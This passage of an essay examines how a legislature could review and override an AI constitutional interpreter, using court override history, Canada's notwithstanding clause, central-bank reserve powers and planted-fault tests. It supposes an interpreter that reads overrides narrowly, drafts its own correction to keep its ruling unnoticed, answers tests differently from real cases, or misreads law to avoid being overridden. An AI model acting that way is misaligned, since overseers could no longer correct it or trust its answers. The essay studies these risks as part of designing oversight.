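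Another remedy is to collect human judgments before anyone sees the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The AI's answer is overridden only if both people independently reject it. Suppose the interpreter is right on 95% of legal questions with two possible answers, and each lawyer is right on 80%. In 1,000 rulings, the lawyers would correct 32 of the 50 wrong ones and spoil 38 of the 950 right ones, so accuracy would fall to 94.4%. But if leaving a wrong ruling in force does four times as much harm as overriding a right one, the procedure would still do more good than harm. With an interpreter that is right 99.5% of the time, the same lawyers would correct about 3 rulings and spoil 40, and the procedure would do more harm than good.

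### Too much trust and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's answer even when it is better than a person's. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a review of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and that the matter does not need personal treatment.

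Legislators might accept an AI interpreter's ruling on pension accounting with little scrutiny but resist one on adoption or religious dress. The resistance would do some good, since rulings on family life and religion probably involve more value choices than rulings on accounting. But a legislator's discomfort with a machine deciding about families is not evidence that the AI misread the adoption clause.

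Careful members can still have automation bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave non-experts answers from an AI that participants knew was usually but not always right. After researching the questions online, participants became more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. In another experiment, participants who first read arguments for both possible answers did better on questions the AI had got wrong, but not better overall. A committee that spends a week researching a ruling may likewise become more confident in it without getting better at judging whether it is sound.

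Evidence from courts partly contradicts the fear of automation bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, finds little sign that judges rely too much on AI. In the first randomised trial in a working court, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and their errors about reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see the recommendations. In Virginia, recommendations influenced sentencing less over time.

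Judges might, however, follow a recommendation for reasons other than belief. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied an American court that gave bail judges recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation protects the judge from some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. An interpreter's ruling would protect legislators in the same way. A member who votes to let it stand can say that the expert body required it, while a member who votes to override it is responsible for whatever follows. For that member, C1 and C2 partly reflect the blame for a wrong decision, which may bear little relation to the harm to the public.

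### A chamber is not a judge

Bail judges usually decided alone, from a written report, before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. A legislature decides collectively, over weeks or months, and usually along party lines. Each of these differences changes what the evidence on bail judges implies for legislatures.

Having many members could greatly help a legislature judge whether a ruling is correct. If 101 members each had a 60% chance of judging it correctly, and judged independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Party discipline removes most of that benefit. If every member votes as one party leader decides, the chance of being right falls back to 60%. Having many members also makes the legislature's judgment worse when most of them share a misconception. If each had only a 45% chance of being right, an independent majority would be right about 16% of the time.

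When the dispute is over whether the AI misread the law, the obvious choice is a free vote, in which parties do not tell members how to vote. The case for a free vote is weaker when the dispute is over values, such as how to weigh privacy against detection. Voters elect parties partly for their values, so a party-line vote on such a question is normal.

Requiring legislators to wait several weeks between proposing an override and voting on it might keep them from overreacting to a shocking event. The weaker bail judges returned to their usual release rates by the fourth shift after the violent crime. But campaigns and newspapers can keep a kidnapping in the public mind far longer than a judge remembers someone else's case, and a deadline may force legislators to vote while feelings are high.

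A legislature would also struggle to identify which of its members, like the better judges, override well. Angelova and colleagues needed tens of thousands of decisions with known outcomes to tell the better judges from the rest, whereas members might vote on only a handful of overrides a year. If legislators resemble judges, seniority and party would be poor guides, so party leaders should not fill the review committee by seniority. The legislature could instead test members on settled cases and choose those who catch real mistakes without raising many false alarms.

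### Thayer's rule turned round

Courts have their own tradition of restraint in overruling another institution. In 1893, James Bradley Thayer argued in *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law* that judges should strike down a law only when the legislature has made a very clear mistake about the constitution. In his view, a judge who thinks a law unconstitutional should still uphold it if a reasonable person could think otherwise.

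Reversed, the rule would let a legislature override the interpreter only when the interpreter has made a very clear mistake. If "very clear" means a threshold of 90% certainty that the ruling is wrong, the rule implies that overriding a right ruling is nine times as bad as leaving a wrong one in place. That ratio is hard to defend for all rulings, but it is about right for one that stops a government from postponing an election.

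Some of Thayer's reasons do not apply when his rule is reversed. He wanted unelected judges to respect a choice that the constitution had given to elected lawmakers. A legislature that followed the reversed rule would be deferring to an unelected machine, so his democratic argument counts against it. The interpreter's skill is still a strong reason to defer on whether a law has been misread, but a weak one on how to choose between values. Under the full reversed rule, members would have to accept any reasonable weighing of privacy against detection that the interpreter chose.

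A clear-mistake rule also needs a definition of "clear". Law & Liberty's *Why Thayer is Clearly Mistaken about Judicial Restraint* argues that Thayer misread early American cases in which judges said they would strike down only laws in "manifest contradiction" with the Constitution. Whatever those judges meant, a contradiction can be manifest at first sight or only after someone has worked through the text. A member skimming a long opinion could miss that the interpreter uses "correspondence" in two ways, even though this is plain when paragraphs 40 and 112 are read side by side. If mistakes had to be obvious at first sight, a very able interpreter would never make a clear one, and the rule would become as empty as Canada's credible-argument standard.

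A better version would apply to the vote the rule that checkers may submit only specific, testable claims, so that members would override an alleged misreading only if they had confirmed such a claim for themselves. This test would miss most mistakes but rarely condemn a sound ruling. Suppose it catches 10% of wrong rulings and wrongly condemns 0.1% of right ones. With 10,000 rulings a year, 50 of them wrong, members would correct 5 and wrongly override about 10. Overriding whenever the better checker objected would correct 30 and wrongly override 199. If overriding a right ruling does one unit of harm and leaving a wrong one in place does four, the strict test would reduce total harm by about 10 units, and the looser one would increase it by 79.

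## Writing an override that the interpreter will follow

After members vote to override a ruling, someone has to draft the text, and the interpreter will decide what that text means. The override changes almost nothing if the interpreter reads it too narrowly, and people may lose protection that no member voted to remove if it reads it too broadly.

### Three forms of override

An *outcome reversal* restores the law that the interpreter struck down. A *replacement rule* sets out what laws on the subject may do from now on. A *reading instruction* tells the interpreter what a word in the founding text means. The table gives a draft of each for the call-records ruling.

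| Form | Draft | A narrow reading | A broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reversal | "The Call Records Act applies despite the ruling." | Saves the Act only as it stood that day, so the next amendment to it falls | Shields the Act from every clause of the charter, including equality |
| Replacement rule | "A law may require phone companies to keep records of calls for up to twelve months." | Covers calls but not messages | Lets companies keep the caller's location, or a recording |
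| Reading instruction | "In the charter, 'correspondence' means the content of a message." | Treats the subject line of an email as content | Lets a later law list everyone who writes to a newspaper |

Each of the narrow readings is defensible. Most people would agree that a text message is not a call, but detectives looking for a kidnapper may want the messages more than the calls. Drafters who notice the gap might add "and messages". But the usual record of a message is the message itself, so the new draft would let companies store what people wrote. To prevent that, the drafters would have to list the details that companies may keep, such as the time and both parties' numbers or account names.

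An outcome reversal is the hardest form of override to apply too broadly, but it leaves the interpreter's reasoning in place. "Correspondence" still covers the fact of a call, so the interpreter may strike down next year's law on parcel records for the same reason. A reading instruction has the widest effect because it changes what a word in the charter means in every later case, much as an amendment would, though the text stays the same. A legislature that wants that change to be permanent should amend the charter. If it only wants to correct the interpreter on communications records, it can limit the instruction to laws about them and give it an end date.

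The right form for an override depends on why members object to the interpretation. Members who object only because they think twelve months is reasonable should enact a replacement rule that states the period. Members who found that the interpreter used "correspondence" in two senses may need an instruction on how to read that word in that setting only.

### What American courts did with overrides

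The US Congress has long experience of correcting courts' readings of statutes, but its task is easier because it can rewrite a statute it thinks the Supreme Court has misread. A legislature overriding an AI interpreter leaves the founding text unchanged, so its drafters have only the words of the override to work with.

*Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) found 286 overrides of 275 Supreme Court decisions. Most were routine updates, often with bipartisan support, and only a minority were rebukes to the Court for misreading Congress. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell steeply after 1998.

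The law professor Richard Hasen dated the fall in overrides to 1991 and blamed polarisation between the parties. Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo (2015), in *The Conscious Congress*, replied that the three Congresses with the most overrides came after that date. They gave more weight to Congress's turn towards subjects such as national security and benefit programmes, in which courts play a smaller part. Whatever the cause, a legislature that rarely passes overrides will rarely return to repair one that went wrong.

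Christiansen and Eskridge also found that federal agencies were noticeably involved in 70% of the overrides, and that Congress adopted the agency's view in three-quarters of those. In the call-records dispute, the counterpart to these agencies would be the ministry that defended the law and lost. It knows which records the police use, so it would draft competently, but it would also have a strong incentive to draft broadly.

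It can be hard to tell whether Congress has overridden a decision. The two researchers followed up rulings that a legal database marked as superseded by statute, and found that about half had not been overridden. If specialists have to investigate whether a ruling was overridden, an interpreter can easily find grounds to conclude that it survived.

The law professor Deborah Widiss calls an overridden decision that courts keep applying a "shadow precedent". Congress can change a statute but cannot erase the decision that interpreted it, so judges must work out how much of the old reasoning still applies. According to Widiss, they often read the override narrowly and fall back on the old interpretation.

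An override can leave some effects of the rejected ruling in place. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that an employer's disability plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating against women, and Congress rejected that reading in 1978. Yet in *AT&T v. Hulteen* (2009) the Court let a company pay smaller pensions to women who had taken pregnancy leave before the change, reasoning that the 1976 decision had made the company's leave rule lawful when the company applied it. Similarly, an override of the call-records ruling might not restore convictions that collapsed, or records that companies deleted, while the ruling was in force.

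### The Civil Rights Act of 1991 and *Gross*

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 overrode as many as twelve Supreme Court decisions that had cut back protection against discrimination at work, and its drafters used more than one form of override.

One target was *Wards Cove* (1989), which had made it harder for workers to challenge employment practices that disadvantage minorities when no discriminatory intent had been proven. On one point Congress told courts to apply the law as it had stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the decision. It also allowed judges to use only one memorandum as legislative history on certain questions. Both measures told judges how to interpret the law but left them a good deal to decide, since lawyers disagreed about what the law had been on 4 June.

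The 1991 Act also changed the rule from *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). An accounting firm had declined to make Ann Hopkins a partner, partly because some partners thought she wasn't feminine enough. The Court held that once a worker showed that sex was a motivating factor in a decision, the employer could escape liability only by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Congress thought this rule too generous to employers. Under the Act, an employer that proves it would have made the same decision is still liable, but the worker gets no damages.

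Congress added this replacement rule to Title VII, which forbids discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It did not add the rule to a separate 1967 statute that forbids discrimination "because of" age.

Jack Gross was 54 when his employer, FBL Financial, reassigned him and gave many of his duties to a younger woman he had once supervised. A jury, told to decide whether age had been a motivating factor, awarded him about $47,000. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), five of the nine justices rejected that test. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that Congress had amended both Title VII and the age discrimination statute in 1991 but had added the motivating-factor rule only to Title VII, so it had presumably left age out on purpose. He also declined to apply *Price Waterhouse* to age claims, and required workers to prove that the employer would not have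 acted but for their age. Older workers therefore faced a harder test than the one in *Price Waterhouse*, which Congress had already found too hard on workers like Hopkins.

Thomas's inference was defensible. Congress was amending both statutes and changed the age law in other ways, and a judge who fills in what a compromise left out may give one side more than it had the votes for. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the majority had adopted a test that both the Court in *Price Waterhouse* and Congress in 1991 had rejected.

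In 2013 the Court used similar reasoning within Title VII. It held that the motivating-factor rule did not cover workers punished for complaining about discrimination, because the rule listed five characteristics and did not mention retaliation. The House of Representatives passed bills to reverse *Gross* in 2020 and 2021, but neither became law.

Christiansen and Eskridge warn drafters that if Congress adds a protection in one place, courts may infer that it meant to withhold the protection elsewhere. They suggest a general law barring courts from drawing that inference on particular issues.

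A legislature faces the same problem if it overrides the call-records ruling and says nothing about parcels. An interpreter could reason that members knew parcel records raised the same question and accepted its reading for those records. GPT-4o favored precedent over sympathy in the war crimes appeal, which suggests that a strict system would be especially likely to reason this way. The evidence is weak, though, because that appeal involved no override.

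Drafters can add a sentence such as "Nobody may infer from this Act that other kinds of record have more protection." This blocks the inference from silence, but the old ruling's reasoning may still cover parcels unless the drafters also remove its authority. If they cancel the whole opinion, they may lose parts that members like, perhaps a passage forbidding companies to store what callers said. Cancelling only the paragraph that members reject is safer, such as paragraph 112, where the interpreter gave "correspondence" its broad meaning.

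### Canada: the right form, without reasons

Under section 33 of Canada's Charter, the notwithstanding clause, a legislature can declare that an Act will operate notwithstanding specified Charter rights. Unlike an American override, the declaration does not correct the court's interpretation of those rights, and it lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. In the terms used here, it is an outcome reversal with an expiry date, though a legislature can also use it before a court has ruled.

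Writing an override can take little thought. In 1982, to protest a constitutional settlement the province had not signed, Quebec's legislature passed one Act that re-enacted all its pre-Charter statutes with a standard override added to each. It put the same override in every new statute until 1985.

The Supreme Court considered this practice in *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), in which businesses challenged a law requiring signs and firm names to be in French only. Opponents of the standard override argued that a legislature should name in words the rights it was setting aside, so that members and voters would notice, and should show some link between the Act and those rights. Webber (2023) explains in *The Notwithstanding Clause and the Precedent in Ford* that the justices rejected this argument because judges who looked for such a link would soon be asking whether the override was justified. They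 held that the clause "lays down requirements of form only" and that citing a section number was enough. They refused only to give it retroactive effect, so the blanket override applied from 23 June 1982, when the Act came into force, rather than from 17 April, when the Charter did.

Drafting still mattered in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ford c. Québec (Procureur général)* (1988). Quebec had re-enacted its rule on signs in 1983 with a fresh override, but not its rule on firm names. The court held that the override on firm names had therefore expired in June 1987, and that the rule breached freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter. It also held that both rules breached Quebec's own charter of rights.

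Days later, Quebec used the clause again to keep outdoor signs in French only. In 1993, as that override was about to expire, the province allowed other languages on signs if French predominated, a rule the Court had indicated in 1988 would be justified. The expiry date gave Quebec an occasion to reconsider, which a permanent override would not have done.

Webber points out that the justices in *Ford* were describing the requirements of section 33 itself, which left open whether other parts of the constitution limited its use. *Infirmer Ford*, an article in a McGill University law journal, argues that courts should enforce some limits to keep the override exceptional.

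The November 2026 ruling on Quebec's ban on religious symbols answered much of this. Wagner's opinion, which only two other justices joined, found no limits on the notwithstanding clause beyond those in its text. According to *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026), a post on the Canadian public law blog Double Aspect, a narrow majority opposed reading in further limits.

The challengers also tried to get around the override by relying on rights it did not cover. All seven justices struck down the law's ban on face coverings for members of the provincial legislature, because the clause does not apply to democratic rights. A narrow majority rejected a similar argument based on the Charter's guarantee of sex equality. An interpreter that lost on "correspondence" could similarly strike down the call-records law under freedom of association, because a year of calls shows who belongs to a union.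 Drafters can prevent this by listing every clause in advance, as Quebec did, but then voters can no longer tell from the list which right is at stake.

### Who should judge the reasons

Requiring a legislature to explain its override of an AI interpreter would help voters and make it harder to pass an uninformed reversal. But if the interpreter could reject an override because it found the reasons inadequate, it would be judging a correction of its own work, and as the better reasoner it could find fault with nearly any explanation. The Canadian judges' worry about slipping into a review of the merits therefore applies more strongly here than it did in *Ford*.

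The legislature can avoid the problem by requiring reasons and leaving the interpreter no power to assess them. The override clause could require every override to state:

- which ruling and which paragraph members reject;
- whether they allege a misreading or disagree with a value choice;
- which clauses of the founding text the override displaces;
- which laws it covers, and when it expires.

A clerk can check that an override includes these statements, and the Speaker can refuse to put an incomplete one to the vote. Elliot (1991) examined whether a Canadian legislature can bind itself to a stricter procedure for using section 33. The requirement should be in the override clause, because a later majority may be able to repeal an ordinary statute in the course of passing an override.

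Giving reasons also carries a risk, because the interpreter may treat them as limits on the law. If the preamble says that members want to help find kidnappers, the interpreter may decide that police can use the records only in kidnapping cases. The statement of purpose should therefore either list every permitted use or say that its examples are not limits.

A court's opinion can also inform voters without affecting the override. Four Canadian justices would let courts declare an overridden law inconsistent with the Charter. One of them, Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, wrote that such a declaration can "promote democratic accountability" by telling citizens what their representatives have done, according to *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026). That information could matter most before an election or a renewal vote.

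The power to make such declarations may not be settled law. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, notes that only three justices would have issued a declaration, and that two of them would also have struck the law down on other grounds. A fourth, Justice Sheilah Martin, would also have struck it down on other grounds, so she saw no need for a declaration. Nine judges will hear a Saskatchewan case on the question in March 2027.

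An AI interpreter could likewise publish a non-binding opinion before each renewal, covering any changes, such as a leak of stored records. The opinion would need a strict length limit. Double Aspect puts the four opinions in the Quebec case at 955 paragraphs and well over 110,000 words, and few voters or legislators will read that much.

### Trying the draft on the interpreter

An AI interpreter could apply a draft override to several hundred invented cases in an afternoon. The drafters of the 1991 Act could not ask the justices how they would treat a 54-year-old manager demoted partly because of his age, because US federal courts do not give advisory opinions. Canadian governments can refer questions to the Supreme Court, but a reference covers a few questions and takes months.

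The committee's staff might write 300 cases. Some would come from real disputes, some would be borderline under the draft (a text message, a call made through a game, a parcel log), and some would be deliberately odd. Members would record the answer they want for each case before seeing the interpreter's. Fresh copies of the interpreter would then apply the draft to every case several times and in several wordings, because the wording of a question has changed other models' answers.

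Suppose the interpreter's answers under the replacement rule match the members' in 250 of the 300 cases, and 38 of the 50 mismatches involve messages. The drafters add messages to the rule and run the cases again. The 38 mismatches disappear, but in nine other cases the interpreter now lets companies store the text of messages. A third draft lists the details that companies may keep, which fixes most of the nine.

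Drafters who keep adjusting the wording will end up fitting it to the test cases, so staff should hold back about a hundred that the drafters never see. Matching members' wishes in all 300 cases would give 95% confidence that the interpreter will depart from those wishes in fewer than about 1% of future disputes, but only if the cases were a random sample of those disputes. Nobody can draw such a sample, because some disputes will involve things that drafters can't foresee, just as drafters in 1990 would not have thought of messaging apps.

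The test may also show that members disagree. Sixty may have voted for the override thinking that it covered messages, and some of the others may have voted for it because they thought it did not. A majority often depends on vague wording, so some overrides will fail once members see the cases. That is a drawback, but otherwise the interpreter will settle the disagreement later without a vote.

Staff should also ask the interpreter which earlier rulings it would still treat as good law after the override. *CaseFacts* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for checking legal claims, reports that a standard tool for detecting contradictions was too unreliable to use for finding overturned rulings. That tool was an older, small language model. An able interpreter would probably do much better, but a lawyer should still check its list.

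No experiment has tested whether an AI system's answers about a draft law predict its later rulings. The closest research, *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), tests a simpler skill, whether a model can read a decision and name the earlier case that the decision overruled. A system could do this well and still give as little effect as possible to an override of its own ruling.

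### When the interpreter helps to write its own correction

The interpreter would probably be the best legal drafter available, and busy staff would be tempted to ask it to write the override. This could go wrong even if the interpreter is honest. If it thinks its ruling was right, it may propose text that keeps as much of the ruling as the members' request allows without pointing this out, and the members may not notice what is missing.

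The interpreter's answers could also change what members want. Suppose it tells them, accurately, that the broader draft would let a future government list everyone who phones a newspaper. Alarmed, they choose the narrower draft without hearing that this one would leave detectives with no record of a kidnapper's messages. Both warnings are true, and whoever chooses which one to give influences the vote. In Canada, private legal advice to ministers has shaped bills in a similar way before Parliament saw them.

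A stronger objection is that the interpreter might answer the test cases one way and rule another way in real cases. A new version might read the words differently. The Supreme Court's membership changed between 1991 and *Gross*, so even an honest forecast by the earlier justices could have misled Congress. An interpreter that recognised a test might also tell members what they wanted to hear. That would leave them worse off than having no test, because they would stop looking for gaps in the draft.

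These dangers justify restricting the questions, but they do not outweigh the benefit of asking them. The interpreter will decide what the override means whether or not anyone consults it first. Asking how it would apply a draft gives it no more power over that decision, and lets members object while they can still change the words. Members must protect their own view of what the override should achieve, which is why they record the answers they want before asking. Staff should put the same cases to the interpreter for every competing draft, ask it only how each case would come out, and publish its answers. A lawyer or a system from another company can propose the wording.

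To hold later versions to those answers, the legislature could enact some of the test cases in a schedule to the override. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 similarly attached short illustrations to many of its sections to show how they applied. If the schedule states that the law permits a record of when a text message was sent but forbids a copy of the text, any member will be able to spot a later ruling to the contrary. The list should be short, perhaps the twenty cases on which the drafts differed most, and it should say that other cases may also qualify. Otherwise, the interpreter could treat omissions as deliberate, as the Court did in *Gross*.

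## Testing whether the power still works

If the legislature went ten years without overriding a ruling, critics would call its members a rubber stamp. Members could reply that the rulings were good, and that a legislature should override its interpreter less often as the interpreter improves. The interpreter may instead have learned from debates and elections which rulings the majority would reject, and avoided them. In the call-records case, it might uphold the law because it expects that members would restore the law if the interpreter struck it down.

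An interpreter that follows the legislature's likely view may be doing what members want when the charter leaves open whether twelve months is reasonable. But if the charter plainly forbids the law, an interpreter that upholds it anyway has misread the charter to avoid an override. The number of overrides is zero in all of these cases, so observers need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Powers that governments have never used

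Several elected governments have a similar power over their central banks, which normally set interest rates without taking orders from ministers. Section 11 of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* covers disputes over whether the bank's policy serves the Australian people. The Treasurer, the finance minister, and the board that made the policy must first try to agree. If they fail, the board sends the Treasurer a written statement. The Governor-General, acting on ministers' advice, may then set the policy by order. The government must accept responsibility for the order and put it before Parliament with statements from both sides.

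No Australian government has ever used this power, according to the *Introduction* to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's report on a bill to remove it. In 2023, an independent review recommended removing it. The government lacked the votes to do so, and in November 2024 it agreed with the Greens to keep the power, The Nightly's *Reserve Bank* reported.

The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024) left the override steps in section 11 unchanged. It repealed only the opening subsection, which required the board to keep the government informed, and moved that duty to a new section. InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) called the override an "emergency power". The Treasurer had earlier offered the opposition a version limited to emergencies, according to AAP's *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank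 reforms*, but the law in force since March 2025 has no such limit.

Canada's power is in section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), and Britain's is in Part II, "Monetary Policy", of the *Bank of England Act* (1998).

| | When the government may overrule the bank | Parliament's part | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | After a difference of opinion that talks fail to settle | Receives the order and both statements within 15 sitting days | While the order remains in operation |
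| Canada | After a difference of opinion that persists despite consultation | Receives the directive, normally within 15 days | For the period stated in the directive |
| Britain | When the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it | Both Houses must approve within 28 days, or the order lapses | Three months at most |

Britain has never used its power either, according to *The Bank of England’s statutory monetary policy objectives* (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025). The same seems to be true of Canada, though the source is an undated think-tank article, the Fraser Institute's *Ottawa threatening Bank of Canada’s independent image*.

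### Does an unused power do anything?

Witnesses argued about this at an Australian Senate hearing in February 2024. Johnston's *Former governors want power to overrule RBA to stay* reports that Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the Reserve Bank, said the power would be valuable for settling irreconcilable differences "once or twice a century". Another former governor, Bernie Fraser, called it a "safety valve" and predicted that governments would find other ways to limit the bank's independence if Parliament removed it.

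The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Views on the bill* records further arguments for keeping the power. Macfarlane thought a government without it would respond to a crisis with hastily written legislation. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, warned that ministers might privately pressure board members instead. The economist Steven Hamilton recalled that in the 1930s the Commonwealth Bank, then Australia's central bank, had refused to lend the government money, and the government could do nothing about it.

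Canada's history supports Macfarlane's point about hasty laws. *Don't Take It for Granted* (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025) explains that the Canadian government fell out with the central bank's governor, James Coyne, in 1961, when it had no power to direct him. The government introduced a short bill declaring his post vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill, the Senate rejected it, and Coyne resigned. His successor took the job on condition that the government clarify who was ultimately responsible for monetary policy, which led in 1967 to the government's present power to direct the governor.

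These cases show that a procedure is useful in a crisis, but not that it influences anyone between crises. The most direct evidence of such influence is Macfarlane's recollection that the power "was definitely on people's minds" when he was governor. The source for that quote is the Citizens Party, which campaigned to keep section 11.

Members of the panel that reviewed the Reserve Bank thought the power was unnecessary. Gordon de Brouwer pointed out that nobody had used it, and that Parliament could still overrule the bank by passing a law. He also said that similar countries had no such power, although Canada and Britain have one.

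A legal power can be unusable in practice because the consequences of using it are too severe. The legal scholar Paul Daly, in *Central Bank Independence*, notes that political norms may make a lawful direction to the Bank of Canada inappropriate. Canadians also understand that a directive would lead the governor to resign at once, and markets might panic. A governor who doubts that any minister would accept those consequences has little reason to worry about the power. Kronick and colleagues would nevertheless make the power harder to use, because they want ministers to use it sparingly. They would require the finance minister to put a motion before the House of Commons before issuing a directive.

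Nobody can settle this argument from the record, because nobody knows what interest rates the banks would have set without the power. With an AI interpreter, staff could make the comparison by giving fresh copies the same 500 old cases, telling half of the copies that the legislature may override their rulings and the other half that their rulings are final. If 15 cases came out differently, lawyers could check whether the differences involved value choices or points of law. A change on a point of law would mean that the interpreter changes its reading of the law to avoid an override. The test could miss this if training had made the interpreter avoid overrides out of habit, since the copies would then rule the same way whatever staff told them.

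The central-bank evidence also applies only partly. Finance ministries employ economists who can argue with the bank as near equals, and high inflation eventually shows everyone that a bank has made a mistake. A legislature reviewing an interpreter has neither advantage, so a long run without overrides should worry it more.

### Losing the skill to review

A legislature might review rulings well in the first year and badly in the tenth, even if the interpreter never changed, because people who rely on a good system get less practice at doing the work themselves.

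The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. It compares only colonoscopies that doctors did without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

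The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But this was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as how busy the clinics were. The doctors may also have become less attentive without losing any skill. For a legislature, the distinction between inattention and lost skill matters mainly when choosing a remedy, since inattentive reviewers need reminders and unskilled ones need training.

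Relying on AI may do more harm to people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. The half who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz taken without AI, while the others averaged 67%. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

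Neither experiment involved lawyers. Legal work may differ, because a lawyer who reads an AI's opinion closely still gets some practice. But reading a finished argument gives less practice at noticing what is missing from it, and most of the checks a committee needs depend on that skill.

A shortage of lawyers would take longer to appear. If a machine gives the final answer on the charter, fewer students may choose constitutional law, and firms may hire fewer juniors to do the research from which they learn it. Suppose the legislature employs ten senior lawyers, each of whom needs 15 years of training and then stays for ten. It must replace one a year. If only one trainee in five stays in the field long enough, five people must start every year. A fall in recruitment today would leave posts empty in 15 years, when few people would be left to train replacements.

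Demand for human advocates might instead grow, because an interpreter that decides 10,000 cases a year could create more work for them than a court that decides a hundred. But litigants may prefer AI advocates, so the legislature shouldn't count on that growth. It could pay a group of lawyers to decide perhaps 50 cases a year before seeing the interpreter's rulings. The lawyers would stay in practice, and the legislature could compare their written decisions with the interpreter's.

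Without such people, members would lose both advice and a way to test the interpreter, because the tests need questions whose answers independent lawyers agree on. If every lawyer has learned the charter from the interpreter's opinions, their agreement with it is no more useful than the agreement of the guru's followers.

### Planting faults in the queue

Airports directly measure whether baggage screeners are paying attention. Software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray pictures of real passengers' bags, then reveals that the image was fake once the screener has responded or failed to. Managers can work out how many of the images each screener catches, and screeners get immediate feedback, which legislators almost never receive.

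A legislature could test its committee as it would test an AI checker, by mixing rulings with known faults among sound ones. Suppose the committee receives 40 faulty rulings and 200 sound ones over some period, and recommends overriding 12 of the faulty ones and 10 of the sound ones. Then

hit rate = 12 / 40 = 30%, and false-alarm rate = 10 / 200 = 5%.

The committee can tell faulty rulings from sound ones to some extent. It picked 22 of the 240 rulings and caught 12 faulty ones, whereas picking 22 at random would have caught about four. But it misses 70% of the faulty rulings. If a good flagger chose the 100 rulings it reads each year so that half were wrong, the committee would correct 15 and spoil two or three sound ones.

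With only 40 faulty rulings, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 18% to 45%. The true false-alarm rate is probably between 3% and 9%.

Detecting a decline is even harder. If the committee caught 8 of 40 faults the next year, the drop from 30% to 20% could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, testers would need about 290 faulty rulings each year. A committee that reads 100 rulings a year couldn't finish the 240 in the example. The legislature could divide the test rulings among several panels of members and staff and pool the results over a few years. That would measure the legislature as a whole but reveal little about any one panel.

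The share of faulty rulings in the test also affects the result. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for target objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If one test ruling in six is faulty but only one real ruling in a hundred is, members may look harder in the test than they normally do. The test should therefore contain about the same share of faulty rulings as the flagger really sends. Planting faults permanently would make them less rare, which might also make members more vigilant about real ones.

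Someone with no stake in the score has to choose the faults. The committee would be tempted to ask for easy ones, and so would the company that supplies the interpreter, because if the committee catches most of them, a lack of overrides looks like proof of good rulings. The government might plant faults only in rulings that went against it. The independent officer who flags rulings is a better choice, provided that lawyers from different schools of thought confirm each fault first. The officer should publish old test rulings so that outsiders can judge how hard the faults were to find.

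Putting a subtle fault into an opinion is easier than finding one. A lawyer who could never have written the call-records opinion can remove a sound opinion's answer to an inconvenient precedent, or change what "correspondence" means in paragraph 112. Such edits may leave traces, such as a reply to an argument that no longer appears. A better method is to have one copy of the interpreter write the strongest opinion it can for the wrong answer to a settled question, while another copy writes one for the right answer. Both opinions would then be fluent, and the fault would be part of the reasoning instead of a later edit.

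Even so, the planted faults would be ones that human lawyers could recognise once someone pointed them out. A much more capable interpreter might make mistakes that no lawyer would think of planting or be able to confirm. The test therefore probably overstates how often members would catch real mistakes, and the gap may grow as the interpreter improves. A low score is strong evidence of a problem, but a high score is weaker evidence that members would catch real mistakes.

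Keeping the fakes secret is also difficult, because rulings are public and a member's assistant could look up the case. The officer could use obscure cases and reveal each fake as soon as the committee has made its recommendation, before the full chamber considers it. But this would test only the committee's reading, not the vote. Testing airport screeners with projected images has the same limitation. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had seen such images for years. A legislature should occasionally take a mock ruling through every stage, including the drafting and a practice vote, with everyone aware that it is a drill. No government has ever tried its reserve power over a central bank, so nobody knows which stage would fail.

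### Disputes that have no answer key

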